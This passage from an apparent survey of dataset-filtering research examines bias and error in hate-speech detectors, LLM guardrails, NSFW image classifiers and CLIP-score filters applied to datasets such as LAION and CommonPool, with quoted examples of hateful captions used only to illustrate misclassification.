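| Hate quoted to condemn it | Harmless | 15.6 | 26.6 | 79.8 |
| A reclaimed slur | Harmless | 28.4 | 39.5 | 18.5 |

Across all 29 categories, Perspective caught 89.5% of the hateful cases but accepted only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It flagged nearly every sentence saying that a group does not deserve to die. SiftNinja accepted neutral sentences about every group because it accepted almost everything, including open hatred. The BERT classifiers also missed more hate against some groups, such as women, than against others.

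These percentages do not predict how much of the web a filter would wrongly remove, because the researchers chose harmless cases that they expected to be difficult. The hateful cases may be too easy, since they average nine words and exclude humour and anything else on which people disagreed. ToxiGen, a dataset from 2022, is meant to contain subtler hate, without slurs or swearing. It consists of about 274,000 hateful and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, written by the language model GPT-3.

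### Language models as hate detectors

Developers can now ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is hateful. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four recent Chinese models in September. The models scored between 95.3% and 96.6% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful cases caught and the share of harmless cases accepted. Perspective scored 68.9% in the original test.

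On these cases, language models make far fewer errors, mainly because they wrongly reject fewer acceptable sentences. Even the weakest of the four, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, correctly accepted 84.4% of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it, compared with 15.6% for Perspective. However, HateCheck has been public since 2020, so the models may have seen some of it in training.

Some models still miss hatred of women more often than hatred of other groups. Wang and Song tested models on 325 hateful templates, changing only the group named. Hy4 Preview missed the version about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the average for the other six groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash, while MiniMax had no clear gap. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

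The researchers then gave the models HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. Its gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 points to 6.7, because the definition mentions national origin but not immigration, and the model applied it literally.

Comparing identical sentences removed most of the apparent bias in false positives. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but 8 of its 13 mistakes involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. The remaining over-removal therefore comes mostly from failing to recognise how people use slurs within their own group, and much less from the mention of the group's name.

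Results on real web text are less encouraging. Stranisci and colleagues also ran their three guardrails, which are language models, on the sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged. All three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people.

| Guardrail | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
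| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

The sentences differed in more than the group they mentioned, so the gaps in flagging rates may partly reflect differences in subject matter. For example, Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central America and 6.5% of those mentioning Western Europe. But Shutterstock's list of mostly sexual words flagged 99.3% of the same Central America sentences, so many of those sentences may have been sexual advertisements.

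Instructions can change how a language model judges text without retraining the model. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) asked models to judge hate speech as if they belonged to the targeted group or to another group. The models were more accurate when playing a member of the targeted group, and a detailed description of the person they were playing improved most results further. A filter that used this method would first have to identify which group a text was about.

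There is much less evidence for languages other than English. Wang and Song tested only English, even though their models came from Chinese companies. In a related task, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech in inoffensive language for *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*. The models refused less often on multilingual datasets than on English ones, but the targets that prompted refusals varied by language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent of the English cases. A model could score perfectly on it and still remove reclaimed slurs in the languages that do have them.

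## Nudity classifiers for images

The NSFW classifiers that developers commonly use on images detect nudity and sex. They flag harmless photographs of women more often than those of men, in one case 28 times as often. They also miss racist captions because they check only the image.

### How three classifiers decide

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tests three classifiers that developers have used on datasets or the output of image generators.

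NSFW-CNN is a neural network that gives a picture a score between 0 and 1 for each of five categories: porn, "sexy", hentai (pornographic anime), drawings and neutral. The audit counted a picture as flagged if its porn score exceeded 0.7. RedCaps, a dataset of captioned images, used this network as a filter.

LAION, the non-profit organisation behind LAION-400M and LAION-5B, built its own classifier on top of CLIP, which turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures with similar content. LAION trained a small network on about 242,000 pictures to convert each embedding into a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). The audit again used a threshold of 0.7, although LAION recommends 0.5. LAION did not remove high-scoring pictures from LAION-5B, but published the scores and let users decide whether to remove them.

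CLIP-distance needs no training of its own. CLIP also turns words into embeddings, and the embedding of "dog" is close to the embeddings of pictures of dogs. The developers chose 17 sexual concepts, and the classifier flags any picture whose embedding is close enough to that of one of them. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses this classifier as a safety check and replaces flagged pictures with black images. Leu and colleagues report that the developers have not published the concepts, but *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) lists "nude", "sex" and "porn" among them.

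### Harmless photographs of women

Leu and colleagues ran the classifiers on two sets of photographs in which people had already labelled the apparent gender of everyone shown. The first set was 11,106 pictures from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), which Google collected automatically from the web. The second was 11,628 pictures from MSCOCO, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers often use to train and test captioning models. The team treated all the pictures as safe, so they counted every flag as a false positive.

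| Classifier | Women, GCC | Men, GCC | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.66% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

LAION's classifier wrongly flagged women 28 times as often as men in GCC and about six times as often in MSCOCO. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things, such as playing sport, eating or posing for the camera. The classifier flagged few men, and many of them looked feminine or dressed in ways people associate with women.

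Some of the GCC pictures may really have been sexual. Google collected them with fewer checks, and Leu and colleagues suspect that more of them resemble NSFW material. The actual false positive rate for women in GCC could therefore be somewhat below 18.5%. This is less of a concern for MSCOCO, where the gap is smaller but still large.

The researchers also tested 11,685 pictures of landscapes and objects with no people in them. LAION's classifier flagged one, NSFW-CNN flagged 10 and CLIP-distance flagged 131. LAION's classifier was the most accurate of the three on these pictures, although it was the least accurate on pictures of women.

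A filter with these error rates would noticeably change who appears in a dataset. The GCC sample has 4,037 pictures of women and 7,069 of men, a ratio of 1.75 men to each woman. At the published rates, LAION's classifier would remove about 750 pictures of women and 47 of men, raising the ratio to 2.14.

LAION's own test could not have revealed the problem. *LAION-5B* reports that the classifier was 96.1% accurate on 3,000 hand-labelled pictures, half of them unsafe, but does not break this result down by gender. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 2.9% of the English part of LAION-5B. Even if every flag were a mistake, the average false positive rate would be about 3%, well below the rates for women in both collections.

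### What triggers a flag

Leu and colleagues made pixel maps, which colour each region of a picture by its influence on the classifier's score. For the two classifiers based on CLIP, they covered random parts of the picture and recorded how the score changed. If covering the face lowers the score a lot, for example, the face contributed a lot to it. For NSFW-CNN, they calculated each region's influence from the network's internal values.

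The maps for LAION's classifier centred on faces in almost every picture, and usually on women's faces. In one picture, a woman stood beside a man who was showing much more skin, but the map highlighted the woman's face. The researchers concluded that a woman's face was a stronger signal for these classifiers than a man's bare torso.

NSFW-CNN also reacted to hands and people eating. Leu and colleagues could not tell whether the network associated open mouths with sex or reacted to close-ups with a lot of skin. CLIP-distance flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, presumably because they resemble something on its list of concepts. Neither of the other classifiers flagged pictures that showed only food.

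The classifier may focus on women's faces for the same reason that the word "gay" receives high toxicity scores. If most of the pornography in the training pictures showed women, and few of the harmless pictures did, a network would learn to associate women's faces with pornography. Nobody has tested this explanation for LAION's classifier, and LAION has not said how it chose the training pictures. The maps are selected examples of errors, so they do not show how often each trigger causes one.

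### Skin tone and age

All three classifiers wrongly flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people, in both collections. For LAION's classifier, the rates were 8.4% for lighter-skinned people and 1.9% for darker-skinned people in GCC, and 2.4% and 1.2% in MSCOCO. This is the opposite of the general pattern, in which filters remove more material about marginalised groups.

Leu and colleagues advise caution, because the collections contain about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. In GCC, the rate of 1.9% is only 20 pictures out of 1,048. A small group makes a rate less precise but would not by itself lower it in every comparison, whereas a difference in subject matter could. For example, if the pictures of lighter-skinned people included more women or more swimwear, they would be flagged more often even if skin tone had no effect. The study reports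 gender and skin tone separately, so its results cannot rule this out.

A low false positive rate for a group can also mean that the classifier is poor at detecting nudity in pictures of that group. A classifier trained mainly on pictures of white people might give lower scores to all pictures of people with darker skin. It would then remove fewer harmless pictures of them but miss more pornography that shows them. To check this, researchers would need to measure how much pornography the classifier misses for each skin tone.

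In GCC, the only dataset with age results, the classifiers flagged young people most. LAION's classifier flagged 12.3% of pictures of people aged 15 to 29, compared with 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64 and none of the 223 pictures of older people. CLIP-distance flagged pictures of children under 15 most often, at 9.1%. These figures come from the study's table, but its text assigns the two peaks to the opposite classifiers. Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies in nappies or without clothes, which suggests that bare skin was part of the reason.

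### How much nudity gets through

Leu and colleagues did not measure how much explicit content the classifiers missed. This would have required a reliable collection of labelled pornography, which they had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping. A classifier can reach a very low false positive rate by flagging almost nothing, so their results alone cannot show which of the three classifiers is best.

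Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, measured both errors for three other classifiers. They used 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored. They considered all the art safe.

| Classifier | Pornography flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Censored art flagged |
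|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 95.8% | 8.0% | 34.7% |
| OpenNSFW2 (Yahoo) | 94.7% | 35.8% | 47.9% |
| Private Detector (Bumble) | 72.2% | 7.4% | 21.5% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues say its false positive rate is low because it is more permissive towards nudity in general. NudeNet caught slightly more pornography than OpenNSFW2 and wrongly flagged far fewer of the WikiArt nudes, so a better classifier can flag less art without missing more pornography.

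The gender gap was smaller here than in Leu and colleagues' audit. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes on WikiArt and 5.5% of the male ones, and Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 flagged about 35% of each. All these pictures show naked people, so the comparison does not measure the main problem in the other audit, which was the removal of clothed women.

Art is also unusually hard to classify, and people disagree about where it ends and pornography begins. The rates for censored art are high partly because the researchers used only works that a platform had already removed.

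Qu and colleagues tested LAION's classifier and the Stable Diffusion filter on pictures from LAION-5B. They searched the dataset for terms connected with 11 kinds of unsafe content, and three of them labelled 5,815 of the results by hand. On sexual pictures, LAION's classifier had an F1 score of 0.78, the Stable Diffusion filter 0.83 and NudeNet 0.65. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

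The study does not report precision and recall separately, but if they were equal, a score of 0.78 would mean that LAION's classifier missed 22% of the sexual pictures and that 22% of its flags were wrong. The study's search terms probably turned up more borderline pictures than a random sample would contain, and the labellers agreed with each other only moderately.

The same classifiers did worse on AI-generated pictures, with the score falling to 0.68 for LAION's classifier and 0.73 for the Stable Diffusion filter. They often missed nudity in an artistic style or in grids of small pictures. These weaknesses matter more for newer web data, which includes more generated images than LAION-5B did.

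### Racism without nudity

A web page might show a photograph of a family having a picnic, with the alt-text "They breed like rats and live off our taxes". A nudity classifier would score the photograph near zero because it contains no nudity. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the harmful content is in the alt-text.

Images that are themselves racist can also get through. According to Qu and colleagues, neither LAION's classifier nor the Stable Diffusion filter covers hateful images. LAION ran another classifier, Q16, on its datasets, and this one covers hate and violence but not sex. Q16 also uses CLIP embeddings, but it compares each image with one embedding for morally positive content and one for morally negative content.

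Q16 had the highest F1 score for hateful images in that study, at only 0.53. It missed 31% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless ones in the same category. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model since superseded, missed 14% but wrongly flagged 43%. Both systems classed the same 58 hateful images as safe, including a swastika tattoo and a well-known antisemitic caricature. Qu and colleagues found the study's images by searching for hateful content, so the error rates may differ for ordinary web pictures.

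### Hateful captions in LAION's datasets

An earlier audit, *Multimodal datasets* (2021), had examined problems in LAION-400M, but nobody had estimated how common hateful captions were. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues estimated this in *Into the LAION's Den* (2023) for LAION-400M and for LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They took 100,000 captions from each of LAION-400M's 32 files and each of LAION-2B-en's 128 files, for totals of 3.2 million and 12.8 million.

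They scored the captions with pysentimiento, an open-source language toolkit whose hate-speech model learned to detect misogyny and racism. The model gives three probabilities: that the text is hateful, that it targets a specific person or group, and that it is aggressive. From these scores, the researchers calculated what they called the hate content rate:

hate content rate = 100 × (captions that score above the threshold) ÷ (all captions in the sample)

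In LAION-400M, 0.298% of captions, or roughly 1.2 million, had at least one of their three scores above 0.5. In LAION-2B-en, the rate was 0.344%, or roughly 8 million captions.

The paper's abstract describes this as an increase of "nearly 12%", a deliberately cautious estimate of the relative increase. Birhane and colleagues calculated it by comparing the top of the smaller dataset's 95% confidence interval (0.292% to 0.304%) with the bottom of the larger dataset's (0.341% to 0.347%). Comparing the two rates directly gives 15%. In absolute terms, the rate rose by 0.046 percentage points, or about one extra hateful caption in every 2,200.

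### Whether size was the cause

Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale makes hateful content worse. A larger dataset will nearly always contain more hateful captions, but not necessarily at a higher rate. The rate would have stayed about the same if LAION had drawn the added image-caption pairs at random from the same pool, under the same rules, so those pairs must have differed in some way.

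LAION-2B-en used a looser CLIP threshold, 0.28 instead of 0.3, which let in captions that matched their pictures less well. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation. They also suggest that LAION may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl as it expanded. Both explanations fit a practical link between dataset size and hateful content, since a developer who wants more data often has to accept worse data. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of looser selection.

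The difference between the datasets is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if captions were independent, when nearly 30% of the pairs in LAION-2B-en are duplicates. However, the rate of hateful speech in individual files ranged from about 0.26% to 0.33% in LAION-400M and from 0.30% to 0.38% in LAION-2B-en. These ranges overlap slightly, but the averages clearly differ.

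The hate detector's errors are a bigger problem for the rates themselves. Nobody labelled a sample of the captions, so the detector's false positive rate on them is unknown. If it wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 500, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the rate in LAION-400M.

In the paper's two examples, a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants scored 0.90 for hate, and the caption "slave punished by angry blond mistress" scored 0.97. The headline is hostile to immigrants, but some people would call it ordinary political argument. The caption appears to describe pornography. The detector probably also misses hate expressed through implication, which would make the true rate higher.

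If the detector makes the same mistakes in both datasets, the comparison between them is more reliable than either rate alone. This would not hold if LAION-2B-en contained more of the material that the detector misclassifies, such as pornographic captions. Birhane and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with other detectors.

### How many hateful captions a nudity filter removes

In the same study, Birhane and colleagues divided their sample of LAION-2B-en by picture score, at LAION's recommended threshold of 0.5. Captions were probably hateful in 6.25% of pairs at or above the threshold, which a filter would remove, and in 0.24% of pairs below it, which a filter would keep.

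Hateful captions are therefore about 26 times as common beside pictures that the classifier flags as beside other pictures. The nudity filter would still miss most hateful captions, because most pictures are on the safe side of its threshold. The study does not report what share of hateful captions the filter would remove, but its figures allow an estimate.

Let *f* be the share of pairs that the classifier flags. The weighted average of the two groups' rates must equal the overall rate of 0.344%, so 6.25*f* + 0.24(1 − *f*) = 0.344. This gives *f* = 0.0173, or about 1.7%. The table applies this share to 100,000 pairs.

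| Picture | Pairs | Hateful captions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as NSFW | 1,730 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 98,270 | 236 |
| All | 100,000 | 344 |

On this calculation, removing every flagged picture would remove 108 of the 344 hateful captions, a recall of about 31%. Of all the captions removed, 6% would be hateful (the filter's precision).

LAION's published figures suggest a somewhat higher recall. *LAION-5B* gives the share of unsafe pictures in LAION-2B-en as 2.9% at the same threshold, not 1.7%. Using 2.9%, the filter would remove about 44% of the hateful captions. But the overall rate would then be 0.41%, above the 0.344% that Birhane and colleagues measured, so the published numbers are not quite consistent. One possible reason is that their paper gives 0.344% both as the rate for captions that fail any of the three tests and as the rate for hateful captions alone.

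Either way, more than half of the hateful captions would stay. If the rate of 0.24% held across all 2.3 billion pairs, about 5.4 million hateful captions would remain in the "safe" part of the dataset.

The filter probably removes even less of the racism. Many of the hateful captions beside flagged pictures are likely to be pornographic descriptions that demean women, which a detector trained on misogyny would pick up. There is no particular reason to expect racist captions beside pictures of naked bodies. Birhane and colleagues did not report misogyny and racism separately, so their data cannot confirm this. They also found captions about sexual violence against women beside inoffensive pictures, so the filter misses some misogyny too.

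Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering the text as well as the picture, as DataComp's curators did. They also want dataset builders to publish raw scores instead of a fixed safe or unsafe label, so that someone building a tool for children's stories can choose a stricter threshold than someone generating stock photographs.

### The withdrawal and return of LAION-5B

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023 because of links to child sexual abuse images, not because of hateful captions. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory had found 1,008 links in the dataset to known or likely images of this kind. Most of the images he identified scored above 0.95 on LAION's own NSFW classifier. The images had passed the separate filters that LAION used against illegal content before release.

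On 30 August 2024, LAION released a revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION (2024) reports that it compared the dataset with more than 16 million digital fingerprints of known abuse images and links, supplied by child protection organisations. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 from Stanford. This method finds only images that someone has already identified, but it does not use a classifier and will hardly ever remove a harmless picture.

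LAION then used the old NSFW scores to make two versions. The "research" version leaves out pairs that scored above 0.95 and also had suspicious keywords in the text, about 1.1% of the original dataset. The "research-safe" version leaves out every pair that scored above 0.45, about 3%. The announcement doesn't describe any step aimed at hateful captions. Since 0.45 is close to the threshold in Birhane and colleagues' analysis, most of the hateful captions they counted are probably still in both versions.

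The research-safe version probably also lacks many harmless pictures of women. Leu and colleagues found high false positive rates at a threshold of 0.7, and a threshold of 0.45 flags all the same images and more. LAION uses 0.45 for all datasets that it derives from Re-LAION-5B, so they will have the same errors.

Later audits have looked at who appears in LAION's datasets and what appears alongside them. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find and classify nearly 200 million people in the dataset's pictures. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. In pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the whole dataset. The share who looked Black was 51% higher, and the shares who looked White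 and East Asian were 22% lower.

This pattern could teach a model to associate certain faces with crime, and a nudity classifier would not prevent that. However, a caption with a crime word is not necessarily hateful, and some of these pictures may show victims, police officers or actors. The software's racial labels are also uncertain, since the two people who checked a sample often disagreed with each other.

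*Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) examined a sample of about a million links from the research version of Re-LAION-5B. Fewer than half of the links still worked, and these yielded 79,902 usable faces. One face-analysis program classified between 57% and 61% of the faces as male, and another classified more than 70% as male. Both programs classified between 50% and 60% as White. Women were over-represented among younger adults and men among older ones.

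The nudity filter can explain only a little of this imbalance, because LAION removed 1.1% of the pairs to make the research version. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues did not study the research-safe version, where the filter would have had a larger effect. Neither they nor Girrbach and colleagues counted hateful captions.

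## Filters that match images to captions

A CLIP filter has more influence on who appears in a dataset than a nudity or toxicity filter, because it removes far more. Developers adopted it because it makes models more accurate. But a caption that repeats a stereotype can score higher than a correct one, and a harmless picture with a foreign-language or badly written caption scores low.

### How the filter scores a pair

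CLIP contains two neural networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Each training step took a batch of pairs and moved every image's embedding closer to its own caption's embedding and further from those of the other captions. Words that often accompany a certain kind of picture therefore end up with embeddings close to those of such pictures.

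To filter a pair, a developer runs the image and the caption through CLIP and calculates the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists of numbers position by position and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two embeddings. An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The filter keeps the pair if the similarity reaches the threshold.

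Thresholds such as LAION-400M's 0.3 have no fixed meaning, because different versions of CLIP score the same pair differently. Hong and colleagues report that the top 30% of CommonPool starts at a score of 0.281 with the version LAION used and at 0.243 with a larger version. A pair that scored 0.26 with both would pass the filter only with the larger version.

### A filter chosen for accuracy

Gadre and colleagues compared filters by training a new CLIP model on the data each filter kept and running 38 tests on the model. The best known test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

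| Training set | Pairs | ImageNet accuracy | Average score on 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool without further filtering | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 0.621 |
| CLIP filter, top 30% | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 0.650 |
| CLIP filter plus image filter (DataComp-1B) | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 0.663 |

The image filter in the last row keeps only pictures that resemble ImageNet's training pictures. Each of the three models processed 12.8 billion pairs during training, so those with smaller datasets processed the same pairs several times.

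The CLIP filter is meant to remove pairs from which a model learns little, such as a photograph labelled "blank". Using it to discard 70% of the pairs made the model better, whereas discarding pairs at random did not, which is good evidence that the filter does its intended job.

But most of these tests measure how well a model recognises objects and scenes, so a filter could remove most pictures of older women without lowering its score much. Gadre and colleagues also ran two fairness tests and reported demographic biases in how their models classified faces, but they didn't include these results in the average or use them to rank the filters.

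LAION set its first similarity threshold by looking at examples, although Hong and colleagues write that the developers tuned it to improve the resulting model's performance. *LAION-400M* also describes a safety step, separate from the threshold, that used CLIP embeddings to remove illegal content.

OpenAI did not offer CLIP for this purpose. Its documentation for the model puts every deployed use out of scope and advises against even image search without thorough testing for the specific task. *Multimodal datasets*, by Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, argues that filtering LAION-400M was an unintended use. The objection could be made that building a research dataset is not deployment, though it became weaker once companies used data filtered this way to train image generators with millions of users.

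### Why a stereotype can score higher than the truth

To see how this happens, suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The first stands for "hospital", and the second stands for "woman" when positive and "man" when negative. A photograph of a female doctor has the embedding (1, 1), and one of a male doctor has (1, −1).

In the training data, pictures captioned with the word "doctor" showed men somewhat more often than women, so "a doctor" has the embedding (1, −0.3). Pictures captioned with "nurse" mostly showed women, so "a nurse" has (1, 0.6). For the female doctor and "a doctor", the top of the fraction is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the bottom is 1.41 × 1.04 = 1.48, which gives a similarity of 0.47.

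| Photograph | "A doctor" | "A nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| Female doctor | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Male doctor | 0.88 | 0.24 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the filter keeps the photograph of the male doctor with its correct caption. It removes the photograph of the female doctor with its correct caption, but would keep the same photograph if a website had labelled her a nurse. Both errors occur because the filter can only measure how well a caption fits the pairs that CLIP was trained on, not whether the caption is true or fair.

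Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such simple meanings, and the effect is smaller. But CLIP learned associations of this kind. Hong and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which CLIP labelled men "doctor" or "executive" more often than it did women. According to *Multimodal datasets*, OpenAI's original paper on CLIP reported that the model put about 14% of pictures of Black people into categories such as "gorilla", "thief" and "criminal".

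Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe tried two captions on a portrait of Eileen Collins, an astronaut who piloted a Space Shuttle in 1995. "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, while a caption calling her "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit with the American flag" scored 0.31. A filter using LAION-400M's threshold would have removed the true caption and kept the sexist one.

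They also tested Barack Obama's official portrait from 2012. A caption calling him a former president scored below 0.3, while one calling him an "illegal president" born in Kenya scored above it.

Prejudice in CLIP is only one possible explanation for these results. The housewife caption also mentions the smile and the orange suit in the photograph, which the other caption leaves out, and CLIP may have scored it higher for that extra detail. A cleaner test would change only the word "astronaut" to "housewife". The researchers also chose the two pictures to make a point, so the pictures cannot show how often the problem occurs. Whatever the reason for the scores, the examples still show that a false and demeaning caption can pass where a true one fails.

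### What people found in LAION-400M

LAION published a search page with the dataset. In September 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe searched it for ordinary words and got pornography for many of them, including "Asian", "Nigerian", "Aunty" and "Abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother"). They also saw stereotypes in the results for "CEO" and "terrorist".

The search page used CLIP to rank its results, so some of this could have come from the search tool rather than the dataset. To check, the researchers counted captions directly. They took every caption containing one of three words and searched it and the image's web address for a few terms such as "porn", "sex", "hot" and "adult".

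| Word in the caption | Captions | With one of the terms | Of those, tagged "unlikely" to be NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34% | 79% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 38% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 59% |

The last column shows the tags that LAION had assigned with the help of CLIP. The researchers concluded that these tags were unreliable, but their own count probably includes some innocent captions, such as a shop's listing for a nun costume in adult sizes. If they counted parts of words, "hot" would also have matched "photo". They gave no figure for captions in general, or for a word such as "European", to show how unusual these shares are.

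The count also cannot show what the CLIP filter contributed, because it covers only captions that had already passed. The same limit applies to a later audit's estimate that LAION-400M contains roughly 1.2 million probably hateful captions. Without the rejected pairs, it is impossible to say whether hateful captions pass the filter more or less often than others.

### Who passes the filter in CommonPool

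DataComp's curators released its pool, CommonPool, as it was before CLIP filtering, so researchers can compare the data before and after. Hong and colleagues applied the standard filter to the smallest version, which cut it from 12.8 million pairs to 3.84 million. They then compared pass rates for different groups. The average pass rate is 30% by design.

The analysis began with the identity words that Dodge and colleagues had used to audit C4. Captions containing "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. The word list used to filter C4 had a similar effect.

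Captions with "woman" or "women" had a pass rate of 61%, twice the average of 30%. Any caption with an English word for a person is likely to be in English and to describe something, unlike many captions in the pool, so the higher rate does not mean that the filter favours women. Comparing identity words with each other is therefore more informative than comparing them with the average.

The low rates on LGBTQ+ words have several possible explanations. A photograph seldom shows anyone's sexual orientation, so a caption that mentions it may match the picture less well than one that mentions a red coat. Some captions with "lesbian" are probably pornographic titles that the earlier filters missed, and these have a very low pass rate. CLIP may also have learned hostile or narrow associations with the words. Hong and colleagues did not separate these explanations, and only the last would be a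 bias in CLIP itself.

Results varied more for combinations of words. Captions with a word for Asian or Latin American people passed more often if they also mentioned women than if they mentioned men, while captions with "European" passed more often if they mentioned men. The researchers connect this with the sexualised portrayal of Asian and Latina women in American media, a pattern CLIP may have learned. They included combinations with as few as ten captions, so some of the pass rates are very uncertain.

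They then looked for ordinary words whose pass rate depended on the gender mentioned in the same caption. Captions with "queen", "girl" or "valentines" passed more often when they also had words for women, such as "she" or "female". Captions with "technology", "career", "tall" or "person" passed more often when they also had words for men. Several of these pairings fit familiar stereotypes.

But "Texas" and "comfortable" were also on the men's list, which suggests that chance played a part. The researchers picked the 20 words with the largest gaps in each direction, including words with as few as 100 captions. With 50 captions for each gender and a pass rate near 50%, a gap of 20 percentage points would arise by chance for about one word in 20. The pattern across the lists is therefore more reliable than any one word on them.

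### Faces, age and race

Hong and colleagues ran 100,000 images through Amazon's face-analysis software and studied the roughly 11,000 that showed exactly one face. Pictures of people the software classified as male passed the filter 3.8 percentage points more often than pictures of people it classified as female.

The difference between the genders reversed with age. Among the youngest people, girls were more common than boys in the pool and passed the filter more often, but above the age of 20, men were more common than women and passed more often.

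The researchers repeated the gender comparison with a second method, matching each face to the most similar CLIP embeddings in the Chicago Face Database, a set of photographs of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender. With this method, 24.9% of pictures of women passed the filter (608 of 2,444), compared with 27.6% of pictures of men (847 of 3,070).

The 2.7-point gap is in the same direction but smaller, and only slightly larger than chance could produce. The second method used the same pictures as the first, so it checks the gender labels but does not independently confirm the result.

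The results for race go against the usual pattern. Pictures that the second method classified as Black passed most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian, even though White people made up 66.8% of the pictures. The pass rate was 35% for pictures of Black men and 29% for pictures of Black women.

The race labels are less certain than the gender labels. On held-out photographs from the face database, the method identified race correctly in 90.6% of cases overall but in only 65% of those showing Latina women. The labels also come from CLIP's own embeddings, so they reflect which faces CLIP treats as similar. Pictures that CLIP links strongly with a racial group might also be easier for it to match to captions, which would raise the group's pass rate without making the filter fair to it.

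Captions that mentioned better-paid or more prestigious jobs were slightly less likely to pass, though Hong and colleagues consider the relationship too weak to interpret. Earlier research had found the opposite for text quality filters.

### Exclusion amplification

In the face sample, pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42.1% before CLIP filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this *exclusion amplification*, meaning that an already under-represented group loses a larger share of its material.

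The increase looks dramatic, but a modest difference in pass rates is enough to cause it. Filtering multiplies the ratio of men to women by the ratio of their pass rates:

ratio after = ratio before × (men's pass rate ÷ women's pass rate)

Men's pass rate must be 1.153 times women's (1.639 ÷ 1.421), and it is also 3.8 percentage points higher. The only rates that meet both conditions are about 28.6% for men and 24.8% for women. The table shows these rates applied to a pool with 1,000 pictures of women.

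| | Women | Men | Men per 100 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 1,421 | 142 |
| Pass rate | 24.8% | 28.6% | |
| After filtering | 248 | 406 | 164 |

The CLIP filter lowers women's share of the pictures from 41% to 38%. This change sounds much smaller than it does when stated as the margin by which pictures of men outnumber pictures of women, which rises from 42.1% to 63.9%. Most of the imbalance existed before the filter was applied.

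Some of that earlier imbalance may have come from another filter. Before releasing CommonPool, its curators removed explicit images with a classifier trained on the same pictures as LAION's NSFW classifier, which wrongly flags images of women far more often than images of men. Nobody outside the project can check whether this filter contributed to the imbalance, because the public version lacks the removed images.

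The effects of filters applied in sequence multiply. If a second filter had the same ratio of pass rates as the first, 189 men would remain for every 100 women. A developer who tested each filter separately might consider both gaps acceptable and still end up with nearly twice as many men as women.

Exclusion amplification describes what happened to certain groups and is not a general law. In this audit, it fits gender and language, and age to some extent, but not race, where the largest group had a below-average pass rate that was lower than the rates for Black and Latino people.

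### Language and country

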